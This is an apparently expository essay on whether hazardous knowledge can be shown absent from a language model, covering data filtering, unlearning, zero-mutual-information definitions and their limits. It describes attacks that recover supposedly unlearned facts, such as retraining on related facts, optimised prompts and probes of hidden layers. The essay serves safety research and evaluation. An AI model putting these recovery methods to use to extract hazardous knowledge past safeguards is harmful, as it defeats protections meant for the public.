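# Defining the absence of knowledge from a trained model: why zero information is unachievable and what limits on computation leave

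## What it means to say that a model lacks a fact

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a developer runs the program over an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. A fact gets into the weights because weights that reflect it are better at predicting the training sentences that depend on it.

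Some facts are hazardous, such as a step in making a pathogen spread more easily. A developer might want a model that is good at biology but lacks that step, and might want to tell a regulator so. On one definition of absence, this claim is true if the weights contain no information about the fact. Whether that definition works is a harder question than it looks, and stating it properly takes some background.

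A model's weights do not hold a full copy of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a model can store, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models stored particulars until that capacity was full, then began to learn reusable patterns instead. A true answer can therefore come from a model because the weights store it, or because it follows from patterns in other material, as when a model correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

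### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering means removing chosen material before training, so that it never influences the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They listed suspect terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a classifier. In the strictest variant, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, a little over 8% of those in the main training phase. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. These models did poorly on questions about biothreats and showed no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small specialised body of text) on biothreat material, more than ten times what rival safeguards withstood. However, they could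 still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning roughly that a filtered model needs 7,000 times the computation to become as good at it as an unfiltered one. This slowdown is large but finite, so it does not amount to an absence of medical knowledge. Some current practice is more modest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

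Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces the idea to the European "right to be forgotten", a privacy law that lets people demand that a company delete their data. Deleting a database row is easy, but the data may already have shaped a model by the time the request arrives. The obvious remedy is to train a new model on the retained data, which is the training data without the unwanted material. This retrained model is the usual reference point for unlearning because the removed material cannot have affected its weights, but retraining is very expensive. One early scheme splits the training data into shards and trains a small model on each, so that a deletion request means retraining only one of them. This scheme is poorly suited to large language models, so their developers mostly use fine-tuning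 instead. For example, they may run training in reverse on the unwanted text or scramble the model's internal signals whenever a hazardous topic comes up. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, defines the goal as removing selected knowledge while keeping the model generally useful. Fine-tuning methods do not guarantee this result.

### Hiding a fact and removing it

The natural test of either technique is to ask the model about the fact, but a failure to answer does not show that the fact is gone. Even models from which nobody has tried to remove anything fail to answer questions about facts that their weights plainly contain.

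Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But when they answered without first writing out their reasoning, they failed on 25 to 33% of these facts if the researchers asked about them in different words or in the reverse direction. A model may complete the statement that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

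A model can also hold a fact that repeated questioning does not bring out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three smaller models, drew 1,000 answers to each question, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal signals whether a proposed answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any measure based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to supply the true answer themselves in those cases, so the classifier could help someone pick it from a list of candidates but not someone who could only ask the model questions.

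Unlearning might remove a fact from a model's weights, or it might only hide the fact by blocking some of the routes to information that the weights still carry. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell these apart. They took a set of facts that an unlearning method had supposedly removed, chosen so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. They fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the information were gone, this fine-tuning should not restore the model's accuracy on that fifth. For facts that the models had learned in their original training, it restored at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning, with every method tested.

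A control suggests that the retraining did not simply teach the models the answers. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays reached only 31% accuracy on them, not far above the 25% expected by chance on four-way multiple choice. When Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned a model on those birthdays and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Those methods may have removed the facts or may have hidden them where this attack does not reach. Deeb and Roger are clear that a failed attack does not prove removal.

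### What deleting documents leaves open

Filtering and retraining look safer because they do not depend on finding anything inside a finished model. If no training document contained the fact, it seems the model could not have it.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that deletion works on observed information, the text or images literally used in training. A model also has latent information, which was not presented to it but follows from what it learned. If the training data includes the facts that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model could infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even if no training sentence states it. Their most concrete case is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had no unlicensed,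 in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's holiday photographs from Disney World, and the model can draw something that looks a great deal like Mickey Mouse.

Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school curriculum. If a developer deletes only the documents that print such a formula, the model may still be able to derive it, but deleting all high-school chemistry removes far too much. Copyright raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book, where the person asking doesn't know which quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-word corpus support the behaviour. They found that the choice of what to forget determined both what could be unlearned and what else was damaged.

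Bogen and colleagues conclude that deleting data guarantees nothing about outputs, that blocking outputs is not the same as deleting data, and that policymakers should ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. The first two points seem right, but they leave open how much the remaining data reveal in a given case, and finding out requires a way to measure it. Holiday snapshots reveal a lot about Mickey Mouse. School chemistry might reveal one toxic formula almost completely and another hardly at all.

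### Why anyone would want a formal definition

A developer choosing between filtering and unlearning needs to know what would count as success. A regulator who writes "the model must not contain X" into a rule has to say what would count as a breach, and an auditor who has tried a thousand prompts without eliciting X needs to know what that is evidence of. Without a definition, each of them will use whatever is easy to measure, which can fail in ways they don't expect.

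*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) observes that researchers grade unlearning methods on forgetting, retained ability and leakage, but not on whether the company can give the user any evidence of deletion. As evidence, the paper proposes a score that compares how probable the user's data is under the old and new models. It then describes a system that scores very well. The original model, which still contains the user's data, drafts every reply, and a filter rejects drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model. This may satisfy a user who cares about what the service outputs. It would not protect the data from a thief who copied the company's files, because those files still include the original weights.

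Looking at the new weights alone does not settle the matter either. Liu gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that already lie on it. If you remove one point and fit again, you get the same line. In general, two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so it may be impossible to prove from the weights that a given document was left out. For hazardous knowledge, though, what matters is what the weights reveal about the fact, however it got there.

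### Measuring information in bits

Information theory has a standard way to measure this. The target, Y, is the hazardous fact, treated as a random variable with several possible answers. The fact itself is fixed, but the randomness represents the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know the answer. The weights, W, are also a random variable, because they depend on the training data and on chance in training.

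The entropy of Y is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y and p(y) is the probability of each. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely answers make 2 bits. If one of two answers is already 99% certain, only about 0.08 bits are left to learn.

The mutual information between W and Y is the number of bits by which knowing W reduces that uncertainty:

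I(W;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W),

where H(Y|W) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the weights. It is zero exactly when W and Y are independent, so that seeing the weights changes nobody's odds on any answer.

An example from the textbook by MacKay (2003) shows how the sum works. He imagines a bad disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability 0.1. Suppose that Y is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and that its only trace in the weights is a single bit, X₁, which went through such a drive and so matches the truth 90% of the time. Someone who reads X₁ is left with an uncertainty of

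0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The trace therefore conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so a guess that is right nine times in ten carries only about half of the information.

Now let the weights hold a second trace, X₂, with its own independent 10% error. The two together do not convey 1.06 bits, because they partly repeat each other. What X₂ adds for someone who has already seen X₁ is the conditional mutual information, I(X₂;Y|X₁), and here it comes to 0.21 bits. The chain rule says that the contributions add up when each is counted this way:

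I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁) ≈ 0.53 + 0.21 = 0.74 bits.

Bits of information and success rate are different quantities, and the best guess is still right only 90% of the time. One can be almost 99% sure when the traces agree but knows nothing when they disagree, which averages out to the same success rate as before.

The result that matters most for absence is the data processing inequality. Let O be anything computed from the weights alone: a reply to a fixed prompt, the verdict of a classifier, the result of some attack that nobody has invented yet. Then

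I(O;Y) ≤ I(W;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule, by which W and O together carry I(W;Y) + I(O;Y|W) bits about Y. The second term is zero because O comes from W and adds nothing once W is known, so the total is I(W;Y). The chain rule also gives this total as I(O;Y) + I(W;Y|O), and mutual information is never negative, so I(O;Y) cannot exceed I(W;Y). In the example, copying X₁ through a second bad drive leaves a bit that is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits, down from 0.53, and no later processing of that copy can recover the difference.

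The word "alone" matters here. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues used dangerous information that someone had typed into the prompt, but this did not violate the inequality because the bits came from the prompt.

An adversary is any person or program that tries to obtain the target from the weights. Mutual information places no limit on the adversary's computation. If the weights held the fact as a long message encrypted with a short key, the fact would still count as present, because an adversary with unlimited computation could try every key. A real adversary has limited computation, so the encrypted fact may be as useless to it as no fact at all.

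Demanding zero bits is attractive because, if I(W;Y) = 0, the inequality rules out every attack on the weights alone, including those no auditor thought to try. But the harmless chemistry that makes a model useful may also provide information about the toxic molecule, so a useful model may be unable to meet a definition of absence that requires "no information".

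## Absence defined as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger built their retraining test around a formal definition of removal. Let W be the weights after ordinary training, Y the answer to some question, and U an unlearning procedure, so that U(W) stands for the weights it produces. The procedure removes the answer if and only if

I(U(W);Y) = 0.

Zero mutual information means that a different answer would not have changed the probability distribution of the unlearned weights. The weights vary from run to run because training involves chance, but none of that variation can depend on the answer.

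Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, as it does, or from 1949. Suppose the answer is 1948 in one world and 1949 in another. In each world, a developer trains a thousand models with different random seeds and applies the unlearning procedure to all of them. The definition holds if the two collections of weights have the same distribution. Someone given one of these models then can't guess which world it came from any better than by tossing a coin, however much computing power they have.

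This is a very strict standard. Suppose the only difference between the two collections is the sign of a single weight, which is positive in 60% of the runs from the 1948 world and 50% of the runs from the 1949 world. The best guess based on that sign is right 55% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.007 bits, so the answer is still present under this definition.

The definition's strictness is also appealing, because zero bits would rule out even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody can try every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), so resisting a list of them proves little. One unlearning method they tested had held up well against many automated attacks before other researchers broke it with prompts they wrote by hand. Protection against future attacks matters most for developers who publish a model's weights, because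 nobody can recall the weights when a new attack appears.

However, this guarantee covers only attackers who have nothing but the weights. Suppose the weights store one bit, which equals a yes-or-no answer if a fair coin landed heads and the opposite answer if it landed tails. An attacker who sees only the bit learns nothing about the answer, so the mutual information is zero, but an attacker who also knows how the coin landed can work out the answer. Ruling this out requires a definition that conditions the mutual information on what the attacker already knows.

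### What has to vary

The definition treats Y as a random variable, but the WHO's founding year is not random. If Y is 1948 with certainty, its entropy is zero. I(W;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of Y, so it is zero too, even for a model that answers "1948" every time it is asked. To avoid this absurd result, the definition needs a range of ways the world might have been and an account of what the training data would look like in each.

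Anyone who applies mutual information to a trained model has to choose a probability distribution over possible training data, because a single fixed dataset has no entropy. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026), for example, chooses an "analysis distribution over datasets" before calculating how many bits a model must store about its training data to support later deletions.

If the weights have the same distribution under every answer, the mutual information is zero whether the odds are 50–50 or 99–1. It does depend on which answers are in the range and what else changes along with them.

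The WHO celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023. Suppose that a developer deletes every sentence that states the founding year but keeps the reports of the anniversary. We can imagine two versions of a world where the WHO was founded in 1949. In the first, only the sentences that state the year change, and the anniversary still falls in 2023. The retained data are then identical in the real world and the 1949 world, so the answer counts as absent under the definition. In the second, everything that follows from the founding year changes too, so the anniversary moves to 2024. The weights can then depend on the answer, and the same model can fail to meet the definition. The second version is surely the right one for safety, because a real attacker can subtract 75 from 2023 to get the founding year.

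The consequences of a founding year are few enough to write down, but those of a scientific fact may not be. For example, which mutation lets a virus spread between mammals depends on the shapes of proteins, which depend on chemistry. In a world where a different mutation let the virus spread, some of that chemistry might have to be different, and so would many textbooks. Nobody can say what the training data would contain in that world, so it is unclear what number I(W;Y) refers to.

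One reply is to treat the probabilities as a person's uncertainty instead of as a distribution over possible worlds. Someone who doesn't know which mutation matters can still have views about how the textbooks bear on the question. Y then has an entropy again, but it depends on the person. A virologist may have narrowed the question to two candidates while a layperson would have to consider hundreds, so anyone claiming absence would have to specify whose uncertainty they are measuring.

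Deeb and Roger avoid most of this by restricting the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge tells us that the WHO wasn't founded a million years ago, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1948 and 1949. For their test, they require that someone with all the other facts and the rest of the training data could not realistically guess the remaining fact. We can imagine changing such a fact without having to change much else, although the anniversary shows that even their own example needs some care.

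The restriction excludes skills such as programming, because learning half of a skill helps someone work out the other half. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover such skills. The restriction also excludes facts that follow from other facts, such as the toxic formulas that Bogen and colleagues say one can derive from school chemistry. Much of the knowledge that worries regulators is probably of these two kinds.

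### Facts that can be entirely absent

For some facts, zero is attainable and easy to prove. Let Y be a person's birth year that someone drew at random, or a random password. Let R be the retained data and S the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. A model trained only on R has weights that are a function of R and S. If Y is independent of R, and S is independent of both, then

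I(W;Y) ≤ I(R,S;Y) (the data processing inequality)

= I(R;Y) + I(S;Y|R) = 0 + 0 (the chain rule).

Mutual information is never negative, so an upper bound of zero means that the model has exactly zero mutual information with the target Y. If Y is a password of eight random lowercase letters, it has about 38 bits of entropy, and an attacker's first guess has one chance in 209 billion of being right, with or without the model. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's computer or the size of the model. It does require I(R;Y) to be zero, so it fails if the retained data R have any statistical connection to the target.

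A carelessly designed filter can create such a connection. Suppose a developer wants to hide the fact that someone called Aidan Li was born in 1965. If the filter removes every document that mentions Aidan Li, the retained data R need not depend on the birth year Y. But if it removes every document containing the number 1965, the deletion makes R depend on Y, because 1964 and 1966 are common in the retained data and 1965 never occurs. An attacker who notices this gap in the model's knowledge learns the birth year.

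Unlearning is more exposed to this problem because the usual methods take the true answer as an input. One method runs training in reverse on the true statement to make the model less likely to produce it. If this lowers the probability too far, the true year becomes the least likely of the four options in a multiple-choice question, and an attacker who knows this can always answer correctly by picking the least likely option. An attacker who knows only that the model never chooses the true year can still rule out the option it does choose, which conveys 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.42 bits. A model that lacked the fact would be right about as often as a blind guesser, so a score well below chance also indicates that the model has information about the answer.

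### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Zero mutual information is a property of the distribution of models a developer might have produced, but an auditor usually has only one model. Deeb and Roger therefore recast the definition as a game. An attacker gets the unlearned weights and most of the removed facts, T, and tries to recover the rest, V. The developer tries to find the unlearning method that minimizes the best possible attack's accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger cannot run the best possible attack, so they used retraining on T, which they expected to be a good one.

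They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each collection of facts had five parts of 157 questions, four in T (628 questions) and one in V. Three collections tested knowledge from the model's original training: the dates of 20th-century events, a general exam called MMLU, and a version of WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They removed near-duplicates from WMDP aggressively, which left 785 of its 3,260 questions on biology and computer security. The fourth collection was the set of random birthdays they taught the model by fine-tuning.

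They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while training it normally on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They applied the methods to facts written as ordinary sentences, but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format.

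The main result, a recovery of at least 88% for knowledge from the original training, is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The unlearning in these runs lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. Exceeding this limit did not help much. When RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy to 25% on material the model should have kept, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates.

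The birthdays were the exception, with high recovery only after RMU. An earlier version of the paper had also reported successful recovery after the other two methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after those two methods disappeared.

They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a shallow way that is easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look better than it is. They had only one collection of this kind, but Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, have since found the same pattern in models that take images as well as text. They taught the models invented faces and landmarks by fine-tuning, then compared these with real ones. In two models, accuracy on the invented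 items collapsed during the first pass of unlearning, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. They also note that fine-tuned facts can be removed perfectly by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. For random birthdays, doing so meets the zero-information definition, by the proof above, but knowledge from the original training has no such earlier version to restore.

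Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that hid facts so well that retraining it on some would not bring back the others. They first taught the model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, the stages through which it processes text, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep others of the same kind, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This result supports the retraining test, but they accept that the test could still fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the rest.

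### Later results with better methods

Newer unlearning methods do much better on this test. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose an explanation for why the older ones failed. There are many ways to make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and some of them damage its knowledge of capitals in general. In their measurements, unlearning that sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. An attacker who retrains the model on other facts repairs this general knowledge, which also restores the answer "Paris".

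Their method confines the changes to internal signals that are specific to the unwanted fact. Over 50 runs, they found that what a model unlearned before its general performance worsened by 0.1% stayed unlearned after retraining, while retraining could usually reverse what it unlearned later. This would explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed far more disruption than that, saw almost no robustness.

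Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on the 20th-century dates with Llama 3.1. The original model answered 68.4% correctly. After RMU and retraining, it answered 64.3% correctly, much as Deeb and Roger would have predicted. When they replaced RMU with a combination of Sondej and Yang's method and a new one of their own, the figure was 30.9%, and the model's score on the general exam fell only from 65.1% to 63.8%.

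One can turn these accuracies into bits. If four answers are equally likely beforehand and an attacker picks the right one with probability a, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

I ≥ 2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3,

where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with odds a and 1 − a. An accuracy of 64.3% means that the attacker has at least 0.49 of the 2 bits. An accuracy of 30.9% guarantees only 0.013 bits. Both figures are floors, and neither comes with a ceiling. If the weights held the dates in encrypted form, retraining might well leave the accuracy at 25% while the mutual information was the full 2 bits.

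Xiao and colleagues offer a theory of why their method resists retraining, but it only describes how fast that one attack works. They divide a model's internal signals into directions, some of which vary more from text to text than others. In a simplified model of training, an attacker who retrains for t steps undoes a share of about 1 − exp(−cσ²t) of the unlearning along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. Older methods mostly change high-variance directions, which recover within a few steps. The new method changes low-variance directions, which recover slowly, though the formula implies that they eventually recover too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even very long retraining would fail to reconstruct these directions. That argument, even if correct, would not rule out other kinds of attack.

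An attack might also put information into a model instead of finding it there. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on questions about others. The model predated the dataset and the test questions concerned different people, so it should have learned nothing useful, but its accuracy rose significantly. Presumably the right answers shared some feature that the model could learn. Sondej and Yang found a possible example in WMDP's computer security questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where retraining raised accuracy, and in 14% of the others.

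Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. The attack they examined reached 55% accuracy on fewer than 1,300 WMDP questions about biology. They estimate that encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have supplied every answer the model got right. They also optimised a prompt on another model, which they had trained on the test questions, and this prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

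This probably does not undermine Deeb and Roger's main finding for the historical dates, because the results of Xiao and colleagues provide a control. Their best unlearned model kept its general abilities and went through the same kind of retraining, yet it scored only 30.9%. If retraining on some dates taught a model the others, that model should have improved as well. Most of the 64.3% score after RMU therefore seems to come from information that was still in the weights.

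### Measuring hidden layers instead of weights

Two related approaches look at a model's hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next while it processes an input. The random variable is easier to choose here because the inputs vary while the weights stay fixed, so we don't have to imagine a world in which the WHO began in 1949.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, measured mutual information in image classifiers. Their label Y records whether an image belongs to the material that the model should forget. At each layer of the unlearned model, they estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and Y, then subtract the estimate for a model retrained without that material. They add up these differences and divide by the same sum for the original model to get the Information Difference Index. A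 score of 1 means that the hidden layers hold as much information about Y as they did before unlearning. A score of 0 means that they hold as much as the retrained model, which need not be zero, and a negative score means that they hold less.

To show why outputs are not enough, they froze every layer of a classifier except the last and trained that layer to imitate the original with the forgotten class blocked. The training took 6.2 seconds. The resulting model beat five published methods on a common test of whether an image had been in the training data, but its index was 1 because the earlier layers had not changed.

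However, the index depends on an estimator. Jeon and colleagues train a network to tell the two kinds of image apart from the hidden states, and its performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is exact only if the network is the best possible one. They report that a classifier with random weights scores −1.28, and they take this as a sign that the index works. But if such a classifier gives every image a different hidden state, an observer with unlimited computation could recover the image, and hence its label, from that state. The true mutual information would then be as high as in the original model. The index therefore seems to measure how easily a trained network can use the information.

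Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a theorem that separates what a language model's output reveals from what its hidden state holds. Let h be the hidden state before the final step, O the next token, C the text so far, and Y the sensitive content, which varies from question to question. Pick one direction in the space of hidden states. Let μ be the average position along it for a given Y, and let τ² be the variance of the random noise around that average. The final step gives every token a score, and ε measures how much a move along the direction changes the scores relative to one another. Then

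I(h;Y) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²) and I(O;Y|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ),

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how spread out μ is, and the units are nats (about 1.44 bits each). Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ε can be zero. If N(μ) is 15 times τ², the hidden state then holds at least 2 bits about Y while the output reveals none.

The theorem has limited scope. For a fact with a finite list of possible answers, μ takes only finitely many values, so its entropy power is zero and the first bound becomes trivial. The proof also assumes noise that is independent of the text and the content, but in a real model with fixed weights, the text completely determines the hidden state. The theorem is best read as an illustration of how suppression can work, and evidence that it happens has to come from the experiments.

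In those experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new final step, or probe, for each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. One question asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John and David Furnish. Two unlearned models answered 2004 and 2000, but probes on a late layer produced the right year, 2005. Earlier work with simple linear probes had suggested that RMU left little hazardous biology knowledge in any layer, but the new probes, which generate free text, recovered a substantial amount. The linear probes had missed it because of their own limits. A stronger probe might likewise recover information that the new ones missed, so a low reading from any of these probes is not evidence of zero information.

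Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to defeat their probes. On a set of news articles, it scored 0.9 for verbatim recall, compared with 56.3 for the original model. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material, its score rose to 26.8. The scores alone do not show whether the probes had failed to detect information still in the model or the model had relearned it during fine-tuning.

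## Why a useful model cannot meet the definition

Suppose that, in place of probes and retraining, someone had a perfect instrument that could read off I(W;Y) directly. A short argument suggests that it would rarely read zero for a model worth having:

1. A useful model correctly answers questions about benign facts, the harmless facts that people want it to know.
2. Taken together, the benign facts bear on the hazardous fact.
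3. Therefore, the weights carry information about the hazardous fact.

In the simplest case, if a model's weights encode the WHO's anniversary, they also reveal its founding year, even if the model never outputs that year.

A real model gets some benign facts wrong, and the ones it gets right may be only weak evidence about the target. Its weights might then hold only the parts of those facts that are unrelated to the target, in which case the conclusion would not follow. Whether it does depends on how much the model knows and how strongly the benign facts bear on the target.

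### The inequality behind the argument

Let B stand for the whole collection of benign facts. Then

I(W;Y) ≥ I(B;Y) − H(B|W).

The first term on the right, I(B;Y), is how much someone would learn about the target from a complete and correct list of the benign facts. The second, H(B|W), is how uncertain someone with the weights would still be about that list. If the weights determine every benign fact, H(B|W) is zero, and the weights reveal at least as much about the target as the list does.

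The proof uses the chain rule to split up, in two ways, the information that W and B together carry about Y:

I(W;Y) + I(B;Y|W) = I(B;Y) + I(W;Y|B).

The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives

I(W;Y) ≥ I(B;Y) − I(B;Y|W).

I(B;Y|W) is how much someone who has the weights would still learn about the target from the list. This cannot exceed their remaining uncertainty about the list, H(B|W), which gives the inequality.

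Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, prove the same thing about a different problem. Someone wants to publish useful data, such as their film ratings, without revealing a related secret, such as their politics. With the weights in place of the published data, their result reads

I(W;Y) ≥ I(W;B) + I(B;Y) − H(B),

which is the first inequality with the terms rearranged. In this form it resembles a fact about reading. If two people have each read 60 pages of a 100-page book, they must have at least 20 pages in common. Likewise, if the model's knowledge of B and B's bearing on Y add up to more than all the uncertainty in B, they must overlap, and the overlap is information about Y.

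To use the inequality, we have to convert a model's accuracy into bits. Answering a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and 99% leaves at most 0.08. These amounts add up across questions, so a thousand yes-or-no facts at 99% accuracy can leave about 81 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no target contains at most 1 bit of information, so the right-hand side can be far below zero, in which case the inequality gives no useful bound.

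The proof works for any part of the collection and for anything calculated from it. We can therefore apply the inequality to only the few benign facts that matter most for the target, or to a single summary of them.

### Two facts that are harmless apart

Let B₁ and B₂ be independent yes-or-no facts with even odds, and let the target Y be "yes" exactly when their answers differ. Y is called the exclusive-or of the two facts. Someone who learns only B₁ knows nothing about Y, because B₂ is still equally likely to match it or not. The same is true of someone who learns only B₂. But anyone who learns both facts knows Y for certain:

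I(B₁;Y) = 0, I(B₂;Y) = 0, I(B₁,B₂;Y) = 1.

An auditor who screened benign facts one at a time would pass both of them.

Now suppose the weights hold each fact with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent. An attacker reads both answers and checks whether they differ. This gives the right value of Y if both answers are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%), so the attacker succeeds 82% of the time. The exact leak about Y is 0.32 bits.

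The general inequality guarantees much less. The uncertainty left about the two facts is 0.94 bits, so the bound is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 bits. The bound is low because it treats all uncertainty about B as if it protected Y, even though the comparison still comes out right when both answers are wrong. At 89% accuracy, the bound falls to zero while the true leak is still 0.29 bits. At 99%, the bound is 0.84 bits, close to the true leak of 0.86. A positive bound therefore proves that there is a leak, but a bound of zero is not evidence that there is none.

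A simple solution in this example is to remove all information about B₂ from the model. The model can then retain complete information about B₁ without carrying any about Y. It answers B₁ correctly every time and B₂ half the time, for an average accuracy of 75%.

No scheme can average more than 1.5 correct answers out of 2. If the weights carry no information about Y, comparing the model's two answers can give Y only half the time. When the comparison gives the wrong value, one of the two answers is wrong. The model therefore gets at most two answers right half the time and one right the other half. A developer can choose which fact the model gets wrong more often, or spread the errors over both, but cannot reduce the average total below 0.5 errors.

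### A hundred weak clues

In the first example, forgetting one fact is enough because inferring Y requires both. In other cases, many benign facts may each provide a little information about the target on their own.

Suppose the target is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and there are a hundred benign clues. Each clue agrees with the target 55% of the time, independently of the others once the target is fixed. One clue carries only 0.007 bits about the target, so scoring documents one at a time would give no reason to remove it. But a majority vote of all hundred clues finds the right answer about 84% of the time. Together, the clues carry about 0.49 bits, which is less than a hundred times 0.007 because the information in them overlaps.

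Removing clues lowers the attacker's accuracy slowly. With half of them gone, the vote is still right about 76% of the time, and with only ten left, it is right 62% of the time. A single remaining clue lets the attacker guess correctly 55% of the time and leaks 0.007 bits, which is still more than zero. A developer who deletes whole facts would therefore have to delete all hundred to meet the definition.

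Real clues would not be so independent, and nobody knows in advance how many there are or how strong each one is. How much real benign data reveal about real hazards is an empirical question. The example still shows that a collection can reveal most of a fact even if every item in it looks harmless on inspection.

### What a model could keep

Weights that correlate with the retained data need not correlate with the hazard, even if the retained data do, because dependence is not transitive. Calmon and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data consist of a secret and an unrelated harmless part, so publishing only the harmless part reveals a lot about the data but nothing about the secret. Similarly, a model might learn only cooking from a corpus that mixes recipes with weapons manuals.

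The question is then how much a model could keep while carrying no information about the target. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, studied a general version of this problem, which they called the privacy funnel. The aim is to transform the data so that the result keeps as much information as possible about the data and as little as possible about the secret. Calmon and colleagues proved limits on both sides. If the model must keep at least t bits about B, the smallest possible leak lies between

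max{0, t − H(B|Y)} and t × I(B;Y)/H(B).

The inequality above gives the lower limit. The upper limit holds because a developer could keep all of B with some probability and nothing otherwise. This keeps the same share of the information about B as of the information about Y, and the best method can't leak more than this crude one.

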